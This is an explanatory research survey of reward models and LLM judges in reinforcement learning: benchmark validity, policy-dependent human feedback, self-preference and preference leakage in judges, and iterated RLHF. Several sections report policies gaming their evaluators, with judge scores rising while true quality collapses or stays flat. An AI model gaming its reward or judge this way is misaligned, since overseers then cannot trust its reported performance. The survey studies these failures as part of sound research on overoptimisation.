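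How far this result supports accuracy depends on the training method. Frick and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Each reward model only had to rank 16 responses per prompt to create the pairs, so the size of the gaps between its scores had no effect. All the responses came from the starting policy, so the policy's drift during training didn't matter either. Frick and colleagues limit the result to this base model and algorithm.

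In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested both uses of a reward model. In their benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. They then used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows six of the 17 reward models. "Tulu" and "Skywork" are two collections of preference data. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their scores aren't comparable with each other.

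| Reward model built from | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

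The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy. One that scored 23 points lower, but came from the same model as the policy, improved it by about six points. Differences in preference data can't explain this, because the gap remains between reward models trained on the same data. The gap exists even though the two lineages, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, are post-trained versions of the same base model. Training the reward model on different prompts from the policy's, as with the Skywork data, also hurt performance, though less.

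The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among 16 responses from the same Tulu model that PPO started from, so they could rank the starting policy's responses well. The failure must come from something else, such as the spacing of their scores or mistakes on the responses that the policy moved toward during training. Malik and colleagues didn't measure reward variance, so we can't tell which from their results. They did find that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, as LLM judges do.

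Only three of the 17 reward models came from the other lineage, and no matching experiment used a Llama Instruct policy. Reward models built from Llama Instruct might therefore train any policy poorly, although Malik and colleagues interpret the result as a mismatch. Either way, the problem didn't show up in the benchmark score or on three other accuracy benchmarks, including the one by Frick and colleagues.

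The benchmark was still useful for rejecting bad reward models, since the three that scored below 45 gave the worst results among those that matched the policy. Above about 50, a higher score made almost no difference to PPO within the same lineage. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished one. Developers can also sample a few responses per training prompt from their own policy, then check how accurately a candidate reward model ranks them and how widely it spreads their scores. Because the policy changes during training, they need to repeat this check with new samples.

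## Do human ratings already depend on the learner?

Fitting a reward model to old labels makes sense only if the labels are still right. They should be if people judge each response on its own merits. But a teacher may praise a beginner for work that would be disappointing from an expert. If raters treat models the same way, the labels go out of date as the policy improves, and even a reward model that fits them perfectly has learned the wrong target.

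### Training a virtual dog

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with scolding and a mild electric shock on the negative side, praise and treats on the positive side, and "do nothing" at zero.

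The researchers programmed each dog to be bad, alright or good in the first two rounds and then to take the alright route in the third, so the dogs didn't actually learn. In the third round, all participants therefore rated the same first step, and only the dog's earlier behavior differed.

| Earlier behavior | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
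| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings after bad behavior differed significantly from those in the other two groups. Fatigue could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as a learner improved, but it can't explain why these groups, which had done the same amount of rating, disagreed about whether a step deserved praise or punishment.

Ratings in the alright and good groups didn't differ significantly, so the experiment supports dependence on the learner but not a full ranking by improvement. If ratings had followed that ranking, they would have been lowest in the good group, because only its dogs got worse.

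MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage as a model of human feedback, but the alright group doesn't fit this model exactly. If a dog always takes the same step, that step has an advantage of zero, yet participants rated it well below zero. They may have been frustrated that two rounds of correction had changed nothing, or they may have compared the dog partly with its past behavior and partly with the best route.

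### From praise to punishment for the same action

Suppose a learner can choose one of three actions, poor, middling or best, with expected returns of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. It already behaves perfectly in every other situation, so these returns stay fixed. The table shows how each action's advantage depends on which action the learner nearly always chooses.

| Current habit | Poor action | Middling action | Best action |
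|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Middling | −0.3 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Best | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |

A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage praises the middling action while the learner is poor and punishes it once the learner is good. The advantage changes sign here because the standard of comparison changes, while later behavior stays the same. In the earlier two-action example, it changed sign because the policy got better at what came afterward. If the learner chooses only between the poor and best actions, the middling action's advantage reaches zero when the learner chooses the best action 43 percent of the time.

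MacGlashan and colleagues argue that judging actions relative to the learner's current behavior makes for good teaching. The learner can tell which actions are improvements even before it has found the best one, and larger improvements earn larger rewards. The trainer can also gradually stop giving feedback, because the advantage of an established habit is zero.

### What happens when the ratings are stored

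TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, trains a model to predict the human's rating of each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that TAMER treats a rating as the action's value under a fixed policy the trainer has in mind. Under that assumption, ratings shouldn't depend on the learner's current policy.

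If the ratings follow the advantage, the agent can unlearn good behavior. The trainer might give a middling action +0.3 early on, then rate the best action close to 0 once the agent takes it habitually. A model that stores both ratings ranks the middling action higher, which can lead the agent to switch back to it. The trainer will punish the switch, so the agent may recover, but it has to relearn something it already knew. Both ratings were right for the policy at the time, and the error comes from comparing them even though they used different standards.

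MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning in a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying near the ball, then trained it to drive toward the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a much larger reward for staying, so this single reward lowered its prediction for staying below its prediction for driving.

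In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback in a simulated grid world, but they point to other experiments in which it did well. They argue that TAMER should choose correctly if its predictions can keep up with the changing ratings. That depends largely on how quickly new ratings displace old ones.

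### Using the rating as the update

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback that depends on the policy. In its simplest form, the update to the policy's parameters θ is

Δθ = α · f · ∇log π(a|s),

where α is the learning rate and f is the human's rating. An ordinary actor–critic algorithm would use the critic's estimate of the advantage in place of f, so the human takes over the critic's job. Any positive rating makes the action more likely, however small the rating is. A single reward for staying still would therefore have strengthened that behavior in the TurtleBot.

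The trainer doesn't have to judge the learner's average performance correctly. The update has the right average direction as long as the expected rating is Q^π(s, a) − v(s), where Q^π(s, a) is the return the current policy would get after action a, and v(s) is any number that doesn't depend on the action. The v(s) term cancels out on average, which is also why an outdated critic is fairly harmless as a baseline. Being equally generous to every action therefore adds only noise, but misjudging what the learner will do next can push the update in the wrong direction.

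With COACH, the TurtleBot chose an action about 30 times a second and learned each of five behaviors in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviors but failed at the two that combined several skills. One of the researchers did all the training and used techniques that suit COACH, so we can't tell from this comparison how ordinary users would fare.

People may also give other kinds of feedback. Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH, a modified version of COACH, converges when the trainer gives the immediate reward, the advantage, or a simple signal for whether the action was correct. The original COACH ignores the discount factor γ, which can lead it to the wrong choice. In their example, one route is worth about 4 soon and 10 more later, while the other is worth 10 soon. The second route is better when γ is below 0.6, but the original COACH acts as if γ were 1 and takes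 the first.

Human ratings are scarce, so Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) reused them in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They stored rated stretches of behavior and trained on them repeatedly, weighting each old action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. People using this method trained agents in the video game Minecraft in 10 to 15 minutes. The weights correct for how often the current policy would choose an action, but they leave the rating unchanged. An early +0.3 for the middling action still counts as praise after the learner has found the best one, so reusing ratings brings back some of the problem COACH was meant to avoid.

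### Comparing behavior with the best possible

Most reward models learn from comparisons instead of ratings, which removes part of the dependence on the learner. If a rater is equally generous to two responses to the same prompt, the generosity cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. But raters may still consider what behavior is likely to lead to as well as what it has achieved so far.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this with a task that costs one point per step. In one short clip the agent moves toward the goal, and in the other it moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but most people would presumably prefer the first. The paper explains such choices by regret, which measures how far behavior falls short of the best possible:

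regret = Σₜ [V^opt(sₜ) − Q^opt(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σₜ A^opt(sₜ, aₜ),

where "opt" stands for the optimal policy. The probability that someone prefers clip A to clip B is then σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model predicted these choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to assigning probabilities of roughly 57, 54 and 50 percent to the choice a person actually made. Regret is the better model, but it leaves a lot of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

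### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

A standard reward model for such clips assigns a number g(s, a) to every step and predicts preferences from the difference between the two clips' sums. Its developers interpret g as a reward. But Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if people choose by regret, the function that fits their choices is A^opt. A^opt depends on the optimal policy, not the current one, so it doesn't become outdated as the learner improves, whereas the dog ratings changed with the dog's past behavior.

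If the model learns A^opt exactly, the mistake does little harm. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage, so no policy can earn a total above 0. The policies that reach 0 are exactly those optimal for the true reward. The discount factor also stops mattering, because the best possible future is always worth 0. Learning can also be faster, because each step's score already accounts for its long-term consequences. In simulations, an agent using the learned function needed less experience than one using the true reward.

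Errors in the learned function can be more harmful. Adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, so the preferences don't determine that constant. Suppose waiting for one step has an optimal advantage of −0.05, but the learned scores are all 0.1 too high. Each wait then earns 0.05, and an agent that maximizes its total reward can wait forever. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step doesn't wait, because the best action scores 0.1.

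Knox and colleagues predicted which approach would do better from the highest total score the agent could get by going around a loop. A positive total gives the agent a reason never to finish, and a negative total gives it a reason to finish even when it shouldn't. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of those 75. Adding examples of steps taken after a task has ended, which all earn 0, brought the scores of the best actions closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem entirely.

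### When regret and reward agree

If each action always has the same result, the intermediate values in the regret formula cancel, leaving

regret = V^opt(start) − total reward − V^opt(end).

Two complete responses to the same prompt have the same starting value, and both have an ending value of 0 because nothing follows them. The difference in regret is then the difference in total reward with the sign reversed, so both models predict the same preferences. This kind of dependence is therefore largely absent from single-turn chat. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, likewise note that most training of language models from human feedback concerns single-step decisions, for which the differences between preference models largely disappear.

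The models also make different predictions when raters compare unfinished work. The strong solver has a 90 percent chance of finishing the earlier half-finished proof, and the weak solver has a 30 percent chance. Suppose another half-finished proof uses a more routine method, which makes their chances 60 and 50 percent. Neither proof has earned any reward yet. A rater should prefer the first proof if they imagine the strong solver finishing the work, and the second if they imagine the weak one. Similarly, a reply in the middle of a conversation may be valuable mainly for what it lets the user and the model do next.

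Developers can influence what raters compare. In experiments with the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved people's choices toward either total reward or regret by showing them the relevant number or training them to work it out. People trained to use total reward still did so when judging a different game, but training in regret had no significant effect there, possibly because participants were tired. Changing only the wording of the question worked in some cases.

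### Recording the policy behind each segment

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that the usual regret model leaves out something important. It scores every action as if the optimal policy would take over afterward. They instead define the negative regret of an action as

Q^π(s, a) − V^opt(s),

where π is the policy that produced the segment.

In the two-action example, action a is worth 0.2 under the old policy and 0.8 under the new one, but the starting state has an optimal value of 1 because an optimal policy would always pick the good continuation. The table's scores cover only the first choice and omit a bonus for varied behavior that Cho and colleagues include.

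| Basis of comparison | Score of a | Score of b | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward received so far | 0 | 0.5 | b |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −0.5 | a |
| Negative regret, old policy | −0.8 | −0.5 | b |
| Negative regret, new policy | −0.2 | −0.5 | a |

If raters judge by the last definition, a dataset that mixes segments from both policies contains contradictory preferences. Recording which policy produced each segment explains the contradiction, which a learning algorithm could otherwise model only as chance. Developers who generate the behavior themselves can easily keep this record, since they know which version of the policy they ran.

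The method, PPL, trains a policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It makes the actions in preferred segments more likely, and it moves the learner toward the policies that produced those segments and away from the policies that produced rejected ones. Cho and colleagues tested it on six simulated robot tasks against CPL, a similar method without policy labels, and P-IQL, which learns a reward function first. The table gives average success rates when each segment appeared in only one comparison.

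| Training data | CPL | P-IQL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 51.1% | 68.7% | 71.7% |
| Mixed policies with 20% and 50% success | 40.4% | 57.8% | 66.2% |

PPL's lead over CPL was already about 21 points on the homogeneous data, so accurate policy labels probably aren't the main source of the gain. In a further experiment that better isolates the labels' effect, the researchers replaced the true labels with a guess, treating each segment as if it came from a policy that always takes the observed actions. Performance fell only slightly on the homogeneous data but substantially on the mixed data, where knowing the policy should matter most.

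All the preferences in these experiments came from a program that estimated regret with the help of a fully trained agent. The results support recording the policy if raters judge behavior by regret, but no people took part, so the experiments didn't test whether human raters do. A person who watches a short clip also has to guess how the policy would continue, just as the dog trainers had to infer what their dog was like from the few walks they had seen.

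## Do LLM judges depend on the model they grade?

Human raters can't grade every response in a long training run, so developers often use an LLM judge. The judge usually has frozen weights and a fixed prompt, and it hasn't been trained on the current policy's outputs. It grades finished responses, so it doesn't have to predict how the policy would continue. Such a judge should apply the same standard to every policy.

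A judge's scores can still depend on the policy when the two models are related. They may descend from the same base model, or the judge's model may have written the policy's training data. The judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own and miss mistakes that it would make itself. In the closest relationship, the policy judges itself, as Agnihotri and Kapoor report for DeepSeek-V4.

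### Does a judge favor its own answers?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provided early evidence of self-preference in LLM judges. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. All three chose their own disproportionately often. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognized their own summaries, self-preference changed in proportion.

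A model that writes better answers should prefer them, however, so later studies looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one. Even then, the judge may simply be unable to tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. For each question that the judge had answered badly, they found another model that had also answered it badly. If s(A, B) is the probability that the judge votes for A over B, their measure is

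s(own bad answer, better answer) − s(other model's bad answer, better answer).

In 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference. On the two sets of news articles that Panickssery and colleagues used, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. These results are based on only 59 and 104 summaries, however.

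The remaining self-preference was concentrated in certain models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was 3 points for the smallest Qwen 2.5 judge and 19 points for the largest. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found large differences among ten judges, but no significant self-preference overall after controlling for quality. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly.

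### Responses from the same family

A policy and its judge are more often different models from the same family than the same model. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied this case with four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). A judge from each family compared responses from every pair of families, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses an average score of 0.620, where 0.5 means an even split. That could be favoritism, or Qwen's responses could be better. To separate the two, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' scores for the same responses. The other three judges gave Qwen's responses 0.544, which leaves a family advantage of 0.076. Yi's responses got 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others, so the advantage was also 0.076. Looking only at the Yi judge's scores would not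 have revealed this advantage, because Yi's responses were weaker and the advantage raised their score to near 0.5.

All four families had an advantage, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The advantage remained after accounting for human verdicts, though the two human annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs. Response order was a bigger problem than family, since swapping it changed the winner in 55 percent of comparisons.

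Familiarity may explain part of the family advantage. A judge assigned tokens in its own family's text a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof that familiarity raises scores, because something else could make text both more predictable and more highly rated. But if familiarity does raise scores, a policy's scores can rise or fall during reinforcement learning as its style becomes more or less predictable to the judge, even if quality stays the same.

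### When the judge's model wrote the training data

Developers often train a small model on responses from a larger one before reinforcement learning begins. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether the larger model then overrates the smaller one. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the same small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another on two public benchmarks.

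For students i and j, let Wᵢᵢ be the win rate that student i gets from its own teacher, and let Mᵢ be the average of the win rates it gets from both teachers. The leakage score is

½ · [(Wᵢᵢ − Mᵢ)/Mᵢ + (Wⱼⱼ − Mⱼ)/Mⱼ].

If each student wins 60 percent of the time when its own teacher judges and 40 percent when the other teacher does, the score is 20 percent. Both teachers judge the same pairs of students, so a difference in the students' quality can't produce a positive score by itself.

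With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6 percent for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a larger Qwen student. Li and colleagues then used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair to vary how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data.

| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
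|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family, same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage barely weakened when the data passed through an intermediate student. It fell to 5.2 percent when the students learned from the large models' preferences between pairs of responses instead of copying their answers.

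The judges could not reliably recognize their students' responses, so leakage doesn't seem to require recognition. Style is a more likely route. A small classifier identified which of the three students wrote a response with 82 percent accuracy. In a repeat with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

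The leakage score shows that two judges disagree, but not which is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human verdicts on pairs that included a response from one of its students. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the student's response was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. Changing the judge's prompt didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

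### Mistakes in common

Similar style matters most when quality is subjective, and Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematical questions. But a judge without an answer key can still accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

Suppose a policy solves 70 percent of a set of problems, and the judge would make the same mistake on two thirds of the rest. If the judge accepts only the right answers and the shared mistakes, the policy scores 90 percent. A policy with the same accuracy that shares only a third of its mistakes with the judge scores 80 percent. Training can remove the mistakes that the judge catches, but removing the shared ones wouldn't raise the score. The first policy can therefore reach a perfect score with a true accuracy of 80 percent. The judge would then miss all of the policy's remaining mistakes, whereas before training it caught a third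 of the policy's mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The observed agreement c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. For questions with m options, the chance agreement is

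c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The formula assumes that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are right 80 percent of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65 percent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80 percent, κ is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.42. An older measure counted two different wrong answers as agreement, which CAPA avoids.

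Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. They first measured accuracy and similarity on multiple-choice versions of the questions, then asked the judges to mark free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51 percent against 41).

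Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. But multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect control for the quality of free-text answers, and Goel and colleagues don't claim causation. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

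### Nine judges, two votes

A panel of judges from different companies looks like a natural remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested one with nine judges from seven families. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost the same as its best member at 71.8 percent.

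For these questions, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with that majority. But Kohli got nearly the same result, 2.0 effective votes, when the judges chose the better of two responses.

### Training against a frozen judge

All these studies graded models that weren't learning from the judge's scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against frozen judges on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold standard was a stronger evaluator, in this case gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores,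 then used these judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect agreement. It also shows how the policies' gold scores changed during training.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold score |
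|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned without copying | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |

Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the highest possible score from the training judge while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Results on the fixed test didn't predict the collapse, since both 14B judges agreed with the gold judge more closely than did the 4B judge whose policies kept improving.

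That improvement was misleading too. When Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to write outputs that the judges, including the gold judge, greatly overrated. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also overrated them. On a public creative-writing benchmark, it preferred one of these 8-billion-parameter policies to a much stronger baseline model about 90 percent of the time.

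The two 4B judges had nearly the same agreement with the gold judge, but the gold scores of the policies trained with them went in different directions. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential. One plausible explanation is that a judge that copies this reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so the gold judge also gives high scores to outputs that the small judge overrates. The experiment didn't test this directly, but it does show that a high score from a second judge is weak evidence of a trained policy's quality if the two judges are closely related, and sometimes even if they aren't.

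### A judge that stayed below the truth

The calibrated mathematics judge of Agnihotri and Kapoor, by contrast, stayed reliable while its policy trained. Its estimate p is an average over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect," and the calibration formula turns p into a reward:

reward = σ(1.036 · log(p/(1 − p)) − 0.556).

A raw estimate of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. Throughout training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of the policy's answers that were correct according to a hidden answer key. The average reward from the conventional judge built on the same model stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below that share.

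A uniform underestimate does no harm in GRPO because subtracting the group's average removes it. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones matters more. When only one of eight answers to a problem was correct, the judge ranked it highest 59 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Training with the judge raised the policy's benchmark accuracy by 4.65 points, compared with 0.65 points for random rewards, so most of the improvement came from the judge's scores.

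The judge and the policy were both Qwen models, so favoritism toward the judge's own family should have raised the rewards. The rewards were slightly too low, but that doesn't rule out favoritism, because Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the adjustment on answers from Gemma, Llama, GPT and Claude models and trained no policy from another family for comparison.

### Do these results conflict?

| | Liu and colleagues | Agnihotri and Kapoor |
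|---|---|---|
| Task | Open-ended requests | Mathematics problems |
| Policy size | 4 to 8 billion parameters | 1.7 billion |
| Judge size | 1.7 to 14 billion | 26 billion |
| Training length | Up to 1,200 steps | 100 steps |
| Standard of truth | A stronger LLM judge | An answer key |

The two studies don't contradict each other. Liu and colleagues' policies trained with reasoning judges improved slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, and then their scores rose rapidly. A run of 100 steps would have ended long before that rise. The mathematics judge was also far larger than its policy, and the right-or-wrong questions it graded left less room to gain points through presentation.

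But an answer key and a short run aren't enough to keep a judge reliable. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small policies against several judges on problems with known answers. One judge's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 57 to 91 percent, but the policy's most likely answers did not become detectably more accurate. Accuracy stayed flat with the strongest judge and fell with the weakest ones, with the smallest policy getting only 2 to 9 percent of the problems right by step 150. The size and calibration of Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge therefore probably mattered at least as much as the task.

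A judge's strength relative to its policy can change during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the frozen judge could solve about 66 percent of the problems itself. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it. The paper tracks the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers at each stage, and treats a decline as the sign of overoptimization. Repeating this measurement in a run of more than 1,000 steps would show whether a large, calibrated judge stays accurate or only takes longer to fail.

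## Does retraining the evaluator on current outputs cure staleness?

If an evaluator is stale because it learned from an older policy's outputs, the obvious remedy is to label some current outputs and retrain it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers do this by repeatedly collecting comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retraining the reward model on them, and training the policy against the new reward model. This loop is usually called iterated RLHF. The evaluator stays separate from the policy, and its labels come from people or a stronger model. Unlike reweighting old comparisons, the loop needs new labels in every round.

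Developers have been retraining evaluators on current outputs for several years. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of its chat model. The team gathered comparisons from the latest version before each new round, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike those it has seen. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a conversational model between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after launch.

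### Small steps and large ones

The straight-line reward model from earlier helps show when retraining works. True quality is 4x − x², where x is the length in hundreds of words, so the ideal length is 200 words. If the policy's lengths evenly cover a 100-word range centered on c, the best-fitting line has a slope of 4 − 2c. Suppose each round of training moves the center by k times the slope.

With k = 0.25, the center moves from 0.5 to 1.25, 1.63 and 1.81, and continues toward 2. No straight line fits the whole curve, but each new line slopes in the right direction for the responses the policy is currently writing. With k = 1, the first slope of +3 moves the center from 0.5 to 3.5. The retrained line has a slope of −3, which moves the center back to 0.5, and the policy alternates between the two forever. Each reward model in this cycle is accurate on the responses it learned from but wrong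 about the ones the policy writes next. Pooling both sets of responses stops the cycle, but the best line through them is flat, so it gives the policy no direction to move.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, connect this problem to the theory of performative prediction, which studies predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy on it, then retraining it on that policy's responses, produces the same reward model. In the example, the flat line at c = 2 is stable. An earlier theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's responses only slightly. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO doesn't generally meet this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover iterated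 RLHF.

### Four rounds in AlpacaFarm

Wolf and colleagues then tested the loop on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. In each of four rounds, it labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds. The researchers varied three design choices.

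| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | The latest round's; all rounds' together; an equal sample from every round, with the total held constant |
| Score the policy maximizes | The latest reward model's; the mean or the minimum over all reward models so far; the score of one model with their averaged weights |
| Where the policy restarts | The original fine-tuned model; the latest policy; a blend of the latest policy and its previous starting point |

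In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at large divergences, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

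By the fourth round, however, the pooled reward model had been trained on four times as many comparisons as the first one, and more data reduces overoptimization even without any updating. The reward model trained on only the latest round's comparisons is better evidence that freshness matters, because it held up much better than the first one with the same number of comparisons. Sampling equally from every round, while keeping the total the same, did slightly better still.

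The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the reward model's score distribution began to diverge again from the gold model's once the policy had moved far enough. This plateau fits Gao and colleagues' prediction that retraining does not remove the overestimates caused by selection.

Combining old and new reward models was less useful than combining their data. With 70 million parameters, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the weights clearly beat using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million, the mean and the minimum of the scores improved the most, and by the fourth round they came close to the results of pooling the data.

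### Policies that never recover

A policy that continued from its latest version kept the errors it had learned from the previous reward model. It overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A policy that restarted from the original model, with comparisons sampled in the same way, improved in every round.

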